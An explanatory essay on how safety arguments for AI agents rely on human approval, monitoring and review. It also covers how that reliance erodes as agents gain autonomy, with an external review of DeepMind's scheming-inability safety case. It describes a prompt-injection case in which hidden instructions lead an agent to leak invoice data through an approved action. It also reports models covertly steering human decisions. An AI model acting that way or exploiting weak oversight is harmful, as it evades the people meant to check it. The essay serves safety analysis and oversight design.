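# When AI agents get more autonomy: safety arguments that relied on human oversight

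## Safety arguments, AI agents and human oversight

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, while an agent can delete a file or send a message itself. Companies that build or use agents therefore need to explain why an agent is safe enough, and the explanation often includes a person who checks what the agent does. This practice predates agents. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that engineers who partly automated critical tasks such as driving and clinical diagnosis have so far assumed human oversight and often built the safety measures around it.

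Agents make that assumption less reliable, because much of their value comes from working unsupervised. Users turn off approval requests, connect the agent to more systems and leave it running for longer. Each of these steps can remove the check that the explanation depended on, even if the explanation itself stays the same.

### From a proposed action to an executed one

A model on its own only produces output, mostly text. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate the model from its harness and its environment. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and credentials and passes on its commands, and the environment is what those commands act on. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ greatly in the damage they can do, depending on their harness and environment.

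The permission system is part of the harness. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a fairly typical one. If the model proposes to run a project's tests in the mode where the developer reviews actions, Claude Code pauses and shows a short description, the exact command and a note that it requires approval. The developer can refuse, accept, accept and stop further prompts for commands of the same form, or accept and hand later reviews to an automated classifier. This pause is an approval step, a point at which the agent must wait for a person to accept or refuse an action.

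Claude Code uses a list of rules to decide when to prompt the user. An allow rule lets a matching command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrow exception. The harness enforces these rules, not the model. If a developer writes "never push code to the main branch" in the agent's instructions, the sentence influences what the model attempts, but only a rule limits what Claude Code will execute. Rules match the text of a command, so they may miss the same program called in a different way. Anthropic therefore recommends sandboxing (running the agent inside a closed-off part of the computer) where a restriction has to hold.

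Even in its strictest everyday setting, Claude Code does not ask about everything. In every mode, it normally runs a recognised set of read-only commands, such as those that list files or search text, without a prompt. When a user answers "don't ask again" to a command, Claude Code usually saves that answer as a rule for later sessions in the same code repository. Anthropic's *permission modes* page also describes a mode that skips the prompts but still enforces deny rules.

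### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the 1980s. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it.

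Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, extended the method to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective defines "safe enough", for example as an annual probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence includes test results, logs and expert reviews. The scope specifies the version of the system, who may use it and how, what the developer assumes, and which changes call for an updated case.

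A premise is a statement that must be true for an argument's conclusion to follow. Some premises have evidence attached, others are listed as assumptions in the scope, and some are unstated because the people who wrote the case took them for granted.

How much safety cases help is disputed. Habli and colleagues favour them but concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, though that is weaker support than a measured fall in accidents. Even a mediocre safety case helps by putting at least some of its premises in writing, where people can check them against the facts.

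### A coding agent and its safety case

A hypothetical company gives its developers a coding agent that can at first reach only the company's source code. In its safety case, the company claims that the agent will not cause irreversible loss.

Most of the argument rests on version control, software that keeps each committed version of the code so that a developer can go back to an earlier one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, likewise treats a coding agent's commits to a repository as reversible and an agent's control commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. But version control does not help if a command deletes work that nobody has committed yet or erases the stored history. For such commands, the company's argument relies on the premise that a developer approves every command before it runs, apart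 from the read-only exceptions above. The evidence might be a copy of the permission settings and a few months of logs that show no losses.

The document's premise is that a developer approves every command, but its conclusion follows only if the developer also recognises destructive commands and refuses them. This stronger assumption is the human-review premise, which holds, stated or unstated, that a person will notice and stop harmful actions by the agent. A settings file can show that the approval prompts appear, but not whether the developer reads them. How much risk the check removes depends on the share of bad commands the developer catches.

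In engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step or premise of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes." Wrong assumptions, missing evidence and overlooked features of the setting produce defeaters, which can appear long after the first version of the case, when the system or its surroundings change.

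*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes two kinds of defeater from the study of informal logic. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim. In the company's case, a log showing that the agent wiped a week of uncommitted work would rebut the claim of no irreversible loss, while a survey showing that developers press "yes" without reading would undercut it. No loss has happened, and perhaps none will, but the approvals are no longer a reason to expect that. Removing an approval step also undercuts the claim, so a clean incident record is a poor guide to whether the argument still holds.

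Reviewers have begun to use defeaters on real AI safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers annotated Google DeepMind's argument with defeaters. One premise they found poorly supported was about what ordinary oversight of people can prevent.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A developer is usually said to be "in the loop" when approving each command, and "on the loop" when watching the agent work and able to interrupt it. Someone may also review the log or the finished change afterwards. Usage varies somewhat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, reserves "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, which is a more distant job than reading one agent's log.

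*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which the person in the loop and the person on the loop differ in kind rather than degree. The process cannot produce a result without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop stands outside the normal chain of events and can only prevent, modify or override what it produces.

Approval, live monitoring and later review differ in what happens when the developer is away. An agent that needs approval stops at the next prompt, while a monitored agent carries on because nobody is there to interrupt it. Later review happens after the agent's actions have taken effect, whether or not the developer was present, so it is weak support for a claim about irreversible loss. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts before or during an operation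 to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly works after the fact by detecting and repairing failures or by creating incentives to avoid future ones. A review may well lead the company to block a dangerous command in future, but it does not restore what the agent has already destroyed.

Approval is not the best choice everywhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates it the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and prone to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The paper recommends combining oversight roles according to what is at stake. Manheim and Homewood warn against arrangements that include a human only to tick a box, with no room for that person's judgement.

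The roles also differ in what the person can see. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In a nuclear plant, the inspector and the operator are usually different people. With agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that the user is often also the overseer, so the developer who wants the task finished is also the one who is supposed to delay it.

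### Autonomy, capability and permissions

"More autonomous" often serves as a loose synonym for "more powerful". The two come apart, and a safety case has to keep them apart.

Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, and illustrates this with two versions of a research agent that have the same model, tools, computer and request. In one version the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and in the other it plans and carries out the research and consults the user along the way.

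Capability is what an agent is able to do, regardless of what its users allow. It depends mainly on the model, though the harness contributes. Permissions are the files, tools, accounts and actions that an agent can technically reach. Feng and colleagues use the word "agency" for something close to this, and their example shows that it can vary independently of autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, so it has high autonomy but can reach almost nothing, while an agent with many tools may ask its user before every step.

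For the coding agent, capability is whether it can write a command that correctly restructures a database, permissions determine whether it has the database password, and autonomy is whether it may run the command before a developer agrees. Zheng and colleagues compare this with an employee who is able to do a task alone but must still ask first. In their view, capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation should consider, while risk, reversibility and accountability determine how much of that autonomy it grants. Published scales of autonomy differ in which of these things they take into account.

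The distinction affects when someone reviews a safety case again. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, the developer must prepare a new one after a set amount of capability improvement, for example once additional training exceeds 10% of the computing power used in the original training. A user turning off a prompt would not trigger this condition. Buhl and colleagues also say that the scope should list changes to the deployment that require an update, such as wider access, but this would cover the prompts only if someone had thought to list them.

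### How the premise becomes false

Lee and colleagues describe how an AI safety case can go out of date when the supplier updates the model, perhaps without notice, and the case no longer describes the system in use. The coding agent's safety case can also go out of date without a model update, if the agent gets fewer approval steps, wider permissions or longer unattended runs.

The most obvious way an agent gains autonomy is through fewer approval steps. A developer gets tired of approving test runs and answers "don't ask again". Colleagues do the same for other commands, and later the team lets an automated classifier do the reviewing. At some point, the claim that "a developer approves every command" becomes false, though no single click seems to mark the change.

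Wider permissions are harder to spot. For example, somebody might give the agent the password to the company's live database to investigate a slow query. Every approval prompt still appears, so the written premise is still true. But version control can't restore deleted customer records, and the approvals now have to stop a kind of error that was not possible when the company collected its evidence. The argument now depends far more on the human-review premise, which may also have become false, because a developer who can judge a code change may not recognise a dangerous database command.

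During an unattended run, no person looks at the agent's actions before they take effect, so by definition no one can be approving every command. If a developer starts the agent in the evening and goes home, either it halts at the first prompt and waits until morning, or somebody has arranged for the prompts not to appear. A developer who reads the log the next day is reviewing the actions afterwards rather than approving them, whatever the safety case calls the role.

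The model and the text of the safety case are the same in all of these situations, so an auditor who checked the model's version number against the document would find a match. The agent may still be safe enough if the classifier catches more than a bored developer did, or if the database password only allows reading. But those would be different arguments, and the company's document does not contain their premises or evidence.

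## What a human check contributes to a safety argument

The company's safety case contains the premise that a developer approves every command. For that premise to support a claim about losses, several smaller premises have to be true as well:

- the developer sees the command before it takes effect;
- the prompt shows enough to judge the command;
- the developer understands what the prompt shows;
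- the developer has time to think about it;
- the developer is free to refuse;
- the harness enforces the refusal;
- the developer's mistakes are independent of the agent's;
- one person can read the number of commands that arrive.

The company's settings file supports only the premises about seeing the command in time and enforcing the refusal.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by asking when human supervision reduces risk. They conclude that the person needs causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowing that the harm is coming and what would avert it), self-control (being able to decide on that action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to avert the harm). These conditions describe one person in one situation, and have less to do with whether the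 developer and the agent tend to make the same mistakes or what happens when thousands of commands arrive.

### How the smaller premises fail

An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from could see that sending it breaks the user's restriction, and the prompt doesn't show this because it covers a single action rather than the trajectory (the whole sequence of actions in one run).

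The same researchers had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests, each using one of four interfaces. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those whose interface also showed the exact command, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. The fourth interface combined the same facts into one statement of the overall effect, and its users approved 24.2%, though with 20 people per interface the difference between the last two groups could be chance. Half of the requests were malicious, far more than a developer would meet at work, so the differences between interfaces are more informative than the rates.

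The developer also has to understand what is on the screen. Manheim and Homewood argue that an overseer generally needs to know a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. For a command that alters a database, the developer would need to know which other programs read from it, and the prompt is unlikely to list them. Reading takes time too. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest one.

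An overseer's freedom to refuse depends partly on their job. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing, and suggest that people who must file a report for each override may stop overriding the system. They also describe a manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings of job applicants but also to invite only the best-ranked ones. A developer who both uses and oversees the agent has a similar conflict.

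A refusal then has to take effect, and an approval has to cover the command that actually runs. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", where the executed action differs from the one the user approved, and their design repeats the check if a command's details change after review. Engineers have quantified the equivalent problem for alarms at chemical plants and similar sites. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the hardware alone fails 2.4% or 4.5% of the time when needed, depending on its grade. An alarm that relies on this hardware therefore cannot have a failure rate as low as 1%, even with a perfect operator, although the operator is in general the larger source of failure.

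Those industries also require the check to be independent. According to the trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a company may count an operator's response as a layer of protection only if the operator did not cause the problem. A developer who gives the agent a careless instruction and then approves the resulting command would fail that test.

### The arithmetic

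Oversight can be more or less effective, and a simple model puts a number on how much it helps. Suppose an agent carries out N actions in a month, each with probability p of being harmful. A person reviews a share c of the actions beforehand and stops a reviewed harmful action with probability d. A harmful action that gets through does damage of average severity S. The expected harm for the month is then

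N · p · (1 − c·d) · S

Here N·p is the expected number of harmful actions, and c·d is the fraction of them that the review stops.

The share c depends on whether the developer sees commands in time. The premises about the prompt, understanding, time, freedom and enforcement determine d, because a failure of any one of them lets the command through. If each of those five holds 98% of the time when the others do, d is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. At 95% each, d is about 0.77. A catch rate of 90% is therefore a fairly demanding assumption. Process engineers commonly assume the same rate for operators who respond to alarms, and Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether they do enough to ensure it.

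All the figures for the company's coding agent are illustrative. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions a month that change something, and 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful. Suppose also that a developer reviews every one and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The agent then attempts 10 harmful actions a month, the developer stops 9 and 1 gets through. If the average harmful action costs $1,000 in lost work, the expected harm is $1,000 a month.

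If the developer reviews only half of the actions, an average of 5.5 of the ten harmful ones get through. Five are in the unreviewed half, and the other 0.5 comes from the reviewed half, where reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions. Even a small gap in review matters when the catch rate is high. Skipping one action in ten raises the average from 1 to 1.9.

If the developer still reviews everything with the same care but the agent does ten times as much, 10 harmful actions get through instead of 1. If the agent instead gets access to the live database and the average harmful action costs $20,000 rather than $1,000, 1 harmful action still gets through, but the expected harm is twenty times larger. All three changes together multiply the expected harm by 5.5 × 10 × 20, or 1,100, from $1,000 to $1.1 million a month. If a different team approves each change, nobody may calculate their combined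 effect.

The company's claim of no irreversible loss does not hold even with the starting figures. If an average of one harmful action gets through each month and the damage is irreversible, the chance of at least one such loss in any given month is about 63%. An imperfect check can support a claim about how often losses happen or how much they cost, so the company would need to restate its objective as a rate.

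### Which premise each change breaks

The three ways in which an agent gains autonomy break different premises and move different terms of the formula.

| Change | Smaller premises it breaks | Terms it moves | Harmful actions that get through per month (illustrative; 1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer approval steps | The developer sees the command before it takes effect | c falls | 5.5 if the developer reviews half |
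| Wider permissions | The prompt shows enough to judge the command; the developer understands it | S rises; d may fall and p may rise | Still 1 if only S changes, but each costs 20 times as much |
| Longer unattended runs | The developer sees the command before it takes effect; the developer has time; one person can read the volume | N rises; c falls to zero for the unattended stretch | 10 if the agent does ten times as much and a developer still reviews it all; 100 if nobody does |

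The changes roughly match three dimensions Zhu and Cai use to describe agents: how much authority they are delegated, how directly their actions affect live systems, and how long they persist. Wider permissions leave c at 1, but p may rise along with S, because a command that was harmless on a test copy of the database can be destructive on the live one.

For unattended runs, a figure of 10 is optimistic. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, 10,000 decisions would take about 45 hours with a conventional prompt and 92 hours with the fullest one. 100,000 decisions would take 450 to 920 hours, or about three to six working months of 160 hours each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes more generally that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends human decisions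 at defined points, chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### Where the formula is too simple

The worked example changes one term at a time, but in practice the terms depend on each other.

The first difficulty is the share c, because the calculation assumes that the reviewed actions are a fair sample. Suppose the developer reviews the riskiest tenth of the 10,000 actions, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. With a 90% catch rate, about 1.9 harmful actions get through, compared with 9.1 if the developer reviews a random tenth. The calculation should therefore use the share of harmful actions that a person reviews, which may be far from the share of all actions reviewed.

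*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters which cases go to a human reviewer. In its test on audits of patient records, an agent's stated confidence determined which answers a person reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues also note that selective review may leave the reviewer with harder cases, so a catch rate measured on ordinary cases may not apply to them.

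The catch rate d tends to fall as N rises. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how users approve by reflex when they get too many prompts, while the agent can do irreversible damage when they get too few. If ten times the volume lowers the catch rate from 90% to 50%, 50 of every 100 harmful actions get through rather than 10.

This dependence is also the best argument for removing prompts. Suppose the developer was so tired of them that they actually caught only 40% of harmful actions, and 6 got through each month. If the company halves the prompts and the developer then reads the rest carefully enough to catch 90%, 5.5 get through, a slight improvement. Whether fewer prompts restore that much attention has to be measured, as do the catch rates that people achieve with real agents.

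A better agent can also make the reviewer worse. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) observes that a test driver's ability to handle failures varies nonlinearly with how often the car fails, and that the driver has a harder time ensuring safety as the car matures. d may therefore fall when p does, and a company that combines its new, lower p with its old d will be too optimistic.

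Correlated errors have a similar effect. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi study cancer screening in which a person reads X-ray films with the help of a computer tool. They model whether the person and the machine fail on the same films, which most methods for assessing human reliability leave out.

Suppose that 5 of the coding agent's 10 harmful actions a month are plain blunders, which the developer catches 95% of the time. The other 5 rest on a plausible misreading of the task that the developer shares, and the developer catches 40% of those, so 3.25 harmful actions get through. If a new model makes only 1 plain blunder a month and just as many plausible mistakes, the agent's harmful actions fall from 10 to 6, but the number that get through falls only from 3.25 to 3.05. The overall catch rate drops from about 68%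 to 49%, even though the developer is just as diligent. A company that estimates d by planting obvious blunders for developers to find would not detect this drop.

Errors can also be correlated across the agent's own actions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists this as one way AI systems differ from human employees, along with their speed and an output that may exceed what people can realistically review. The formula gives the same expected number of harmful actions whether twenty happen in one afternoon or over a year, even though these are different problems. It also assumes that each harmful action is harmful by itself, but the request to send the invoice file was not.

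### Published versions of the calculation

Srivastava and Sah (2026) give a similar formula in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They write the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. If every failure that takes effect causes harm, the second term is the probability that nobody stops the failure, 1 − c·d.

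Their worked example is a lender that processes 1,000 applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and a cost of $50,000 per harmful failure. With little oversight, 85% of failures take effect, causing 25.5 incidents and an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% take effect, causing 4.5 incidents and an expected loss of $225,000. Like the coding agent's figures, these are illustrative. The calculation also applies the 85% catch rate to all failures, although the lender reviews only approvals above $10,000. Separate terms for the share of failures reviewed and the share of those caught would make this assumption visible. If a tenth of the failures were in smaller loans, reviewers would have to catch about 94% of the rest to stop 85% overall.

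Srivastava and Sah measure automation by a single number, the highest of three scores for decision authority, difficulty of override and slowness of detection. Because only the highest score counts, a company whose agent is already hard to override could give it more decision authority without raising its level of automation. They also assume that the failure rate does not depend on automation, that is, that p is constant, though they acknowledge that higher volumes may turn up more unusual cases. They add that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone notices, which would raise severity as well. They have not tested the framework against data.

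The Bayesian proposal is to start from the general rate of harm in a field and update it as an organisation records its own incidents. But incident records alone cannot show how much the human check contributes. An agent that attempts 10 harmful actions a month, 90% of which developers catch, has the same expected record as an agent that attempts one a month with a developer who catches nothing. If the company removes the approvals, harmful actions rise from 1 to 10 a month in the first case and do not change in the second. To separate the agent's failure rate from the effect of oversight, Srivastava and Sah recommend testing before deployment or logging near misses, meaning failures that somebody caught before they took effect. For the coding agent, logging near misses means recording which commands developers refused and why.

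Where such data do not exist, Chatrath and colleagues treat the reviewer's success rate as a stated assumption and calculate the lowest rate at which the whole system would still meet its target. The company could do the same. If the agent attempts 10 harmful actions a month and the company can tolerate 2, its developers have to catch at least 80%. If the agent does ten times as much work and makes 100 attempts, they have to catch at least 98% to stay within the same limit. If they review only a random half of the original 10,000 actions, an average of 5 harmful ones would get through even if they caught every one they reviewed.

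## Finding unstated reliance on human review in published safety arguments

A company can work out how many harmful actions its developers must catch only if it knows that its safety argument depends on developers catching them. This dependence can be hard to see in published arguments, because the sentence that implies it may be about something else, such as what a model can do.

The best-documented example is a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues at the company published in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It addresses scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review of the safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

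### Where oversight enters an argument about ability

Phuong and colleagues make an inability argument. They do not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has good intentions, only that it could not do severe harm if it had bad ones. The reasoning has two halves:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running, and using that knowledge) and also stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
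- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did too badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

In the first half of the argument, human oversight is the reason a model would need so much stealth. According to Phuong and colleagues, ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need the same skill to do so. Their diagram of the argument includes the claim "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm".

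The stealth score that counts as safe therefore depends on how closely people check the model. If they check it less closely than they check employees, it needs less stealth to avoid being caught, and if nobody checks it, it needs none. The same test scores would then no longer show that it is incapable of severe harm.

The reviewers had already noted this doubt after their first reading. They also noted that the paper describes its argument as an inability argument, but its reliance on oversight makes it look more like a control argument, in which safeguards would stop a model that tried to do harm. The label matters because an inability argument seems to need rechecking only when the model changes, while this one also needs rechecking when the oversight changes.

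### What the outside review found

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had the chance to comment on a late draft, but otherwise the team worked from published material. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, which aims for a case with no remaining credible doubts that could change the conclusion. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt it) at every step, and then criticised each other's work.

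The diagram gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the claim about employees. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies behind it, only a short paragraph, and they called the result "an intuitive analogy". For the analogy to work, three things have to be true:

- ordinary oversight has in fact prevented severe harm by insiders;
- people will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees;
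- AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

Phuong and colleagues listed reasons to doubt the second and third but did not resolve them. For example, a company may oversee AI less strictly to save money, and AI may act too fast for its overseers. Lee and colleagues describe a wider version of the problem, in which developers often judge AI systems by comparison with human arrangements that nobody formally certified. An argument that an AI system is "no worse than an employee" inherits any flaws in how companies supervise employees.

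To test the first premise, the reviewers looked for severe harm that occurred under ordinary oversight. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, privileged access to live systems and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm, without skilled concealment.

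CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital's loss was below it. Both incidents were accidents, while the text of the safety case is mostly about deliberate scheming. However, the main claim in its diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is not limited to scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, accidents that ordinary oversight failed to stop are fair counter-examples.

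The reviewers also wrote a counter-case, which argues that the reliance on human oversight is unjustified but does not try to show that severe harm will happen. It starts with what the safety case leaves out: who reviews the model's work, who may approve or block it, how quickly somebody can intervene, how the company would shut the system down, which tasks and tools the model has, and how many copies run at once. The reviewers then argue that real oversight will probably be weaker than the analogy assumes, because the number of reviewers grows more slowly than AI output, trust grows with experience, and teams relax permission gates to save time.

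The reviewers' most concrete evidence comes from one of Google DeepMind's own tests, in which models tried to steer a person's decision and succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time. They consider this a poor test of stealth, since the models may have succeeded by being persuasive or because the person was in a hurry. The cause matters less for the oversight premise, because in each case the person failed to act as a check.

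They add that the oversight may not be independent of the models being overseen. If a company uses its models to write monitoring tools, evaluation software and logging systems, an error or deliberate weakness in that code affects how well people can oversee later models.

One of the reviewers' scenarios shows how more autonomy could weaken the argument. An engineer at Google gives a coding agent access to systems close to production. The agent changes application code and settings, such as rate limits, and writes a plausible summary. Automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage much more likely. A normal variation in load then causes a cascading failure on Google Cloud, which affects payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers judge that stealth and situational awareness would help in this scenario but are not necessary,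 so it could happen even if every test result in the safety case were correct. They consider it moderately plausible without further safeguards, based on expert judgement rather than a measured rate.

### Does a research paper have to describe its oversight?

A reasonable reply is that Phuong and colleagues were doing research. Their main claim is about "AI model X" in "deployment Y", which are placeholders, and a template does not have to include the number of reviewers in deployment Y. Google DeepMind also describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The people who reviewed the safety case could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they acknowledge that they applied the standards for a deployment decision rather than for research.

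The reply is partly right, because a paper about test design can't reasonably be expected to document Google's code review process. But Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, and Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to cover immediate successors for about four months. Both give readers reason to treat the safety case as a statement about a real model in real use.

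The missing detail also affects the research result, because "needs top human-level stealth" is true only relative to some level of oversight, and the tests have no clear pass mark unless that level is given. Phuong and colleagues could have fixed this with a sentence stating the condition, for example that a person reviews every change to production systems before it takes effect. For one of their defeaters, the reviewers similarly suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and not applying the safety case where those mechanisms are missing. They also want developers to label a case as a deployment justification, a methodological sketch or exploratory research.

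Publishing its argument exposed Google DeepMind to this criticism, and the reviewers worry that such criticism may discourage other developers from publishing theirs. They say the gaps reflect the current state of the field rather than a failing specific to one company.

### User confirmations in system cards

In a system card, a developer describes the tests and safeguards for a model or product. System cards are usually less formal than safety cases, but listing a safeguard against a risk implies an argument that it reduces the risk. OpenAI's agent products rely on the user as one of their safeguards.

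Operator was an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, for instance to order groceries. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance when run without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected from users. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI therefore trained the model to ask before actions such as completing a purchase, so that "the user has a chance to intervene before it has an effect". OpenAI credits these confirmations with reducing the risk by about 90%.

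OpenAI's evidence for this is that the model asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have, averaged over 607 tasks. In the formula for expected harm, this is c, the share of harmful actions that reach a person. The test did not measure the catch rate d, which is how often users notice a mistake when the agent asks them to confirm. For confirmations alone to remove 90% of the risk, users would have to stop about 98% of the mistakes they see (0.90 ÷ 0.92).

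That is a lot to expect of users. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. At that rate, confirmations would remove about 41% of the risk. The true figure for Operator may be much higher, because the volunteers faced attacks designed to look harmless, and the wrong pair of shoes in a shopping basket is probably easier to spot. But OpenAI gives no measurement to support the assumption about users behind its 90% figure.

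Unlike Claude Code's approval prompts, these confirmations depend on the model recognising that an action needs one. A model that has misunderstood the task may also misjudge whether to ask. "The agent asks before it buys" therefore describes a tendency of the model, which a new version could change, rather than a property of the software.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the successor to Operator, which added a terminal and access to sources such as Google Drive. The agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of limitations in the evaluation. Among critical actions, the agent asked for confirmation in 100% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These figures give fairly strong support to the premise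 that the agent asks when the stakes are highest, but they don't measure whether the person reads the request.

Small differences between these rates probably mean little, since OpenAI has published different rates for the same versions of Operator. Its earlier addendum on the newer version gave 94% for that version and 92% for the older one, while the later card gave 92.1% and 90.8%.

The second safeguard that involves the user is watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI describes this as "intended to require the user to supervise". The software can detect whether the user is active on the page but not whether they are following what the agent does, so watch mode supports the premise that somebody is present but not that they are checking. OpenAI says it may revisit the feature in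 light of other safeguards and what it learns from deployment. Readers are therefore warned that a premise may change, but OpenAI does not commit to reconsidering the risk when it does.

Other documents show how the premises could fail in normal use. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, the agent can ask the user for feedback and in some cases continue if the user doesn't reply. The entry also lists tasks that require the user's input, such as checking out a shopping cart, so the automatic continuation may apply only to less important questions. OpenAI's help page lists confirmations and watch mode as safeguards and explains how to manage scheduled tasks. If a scheduled task runs while the user is asleep, a confirmation request protects them only if the agent waits for an answer.

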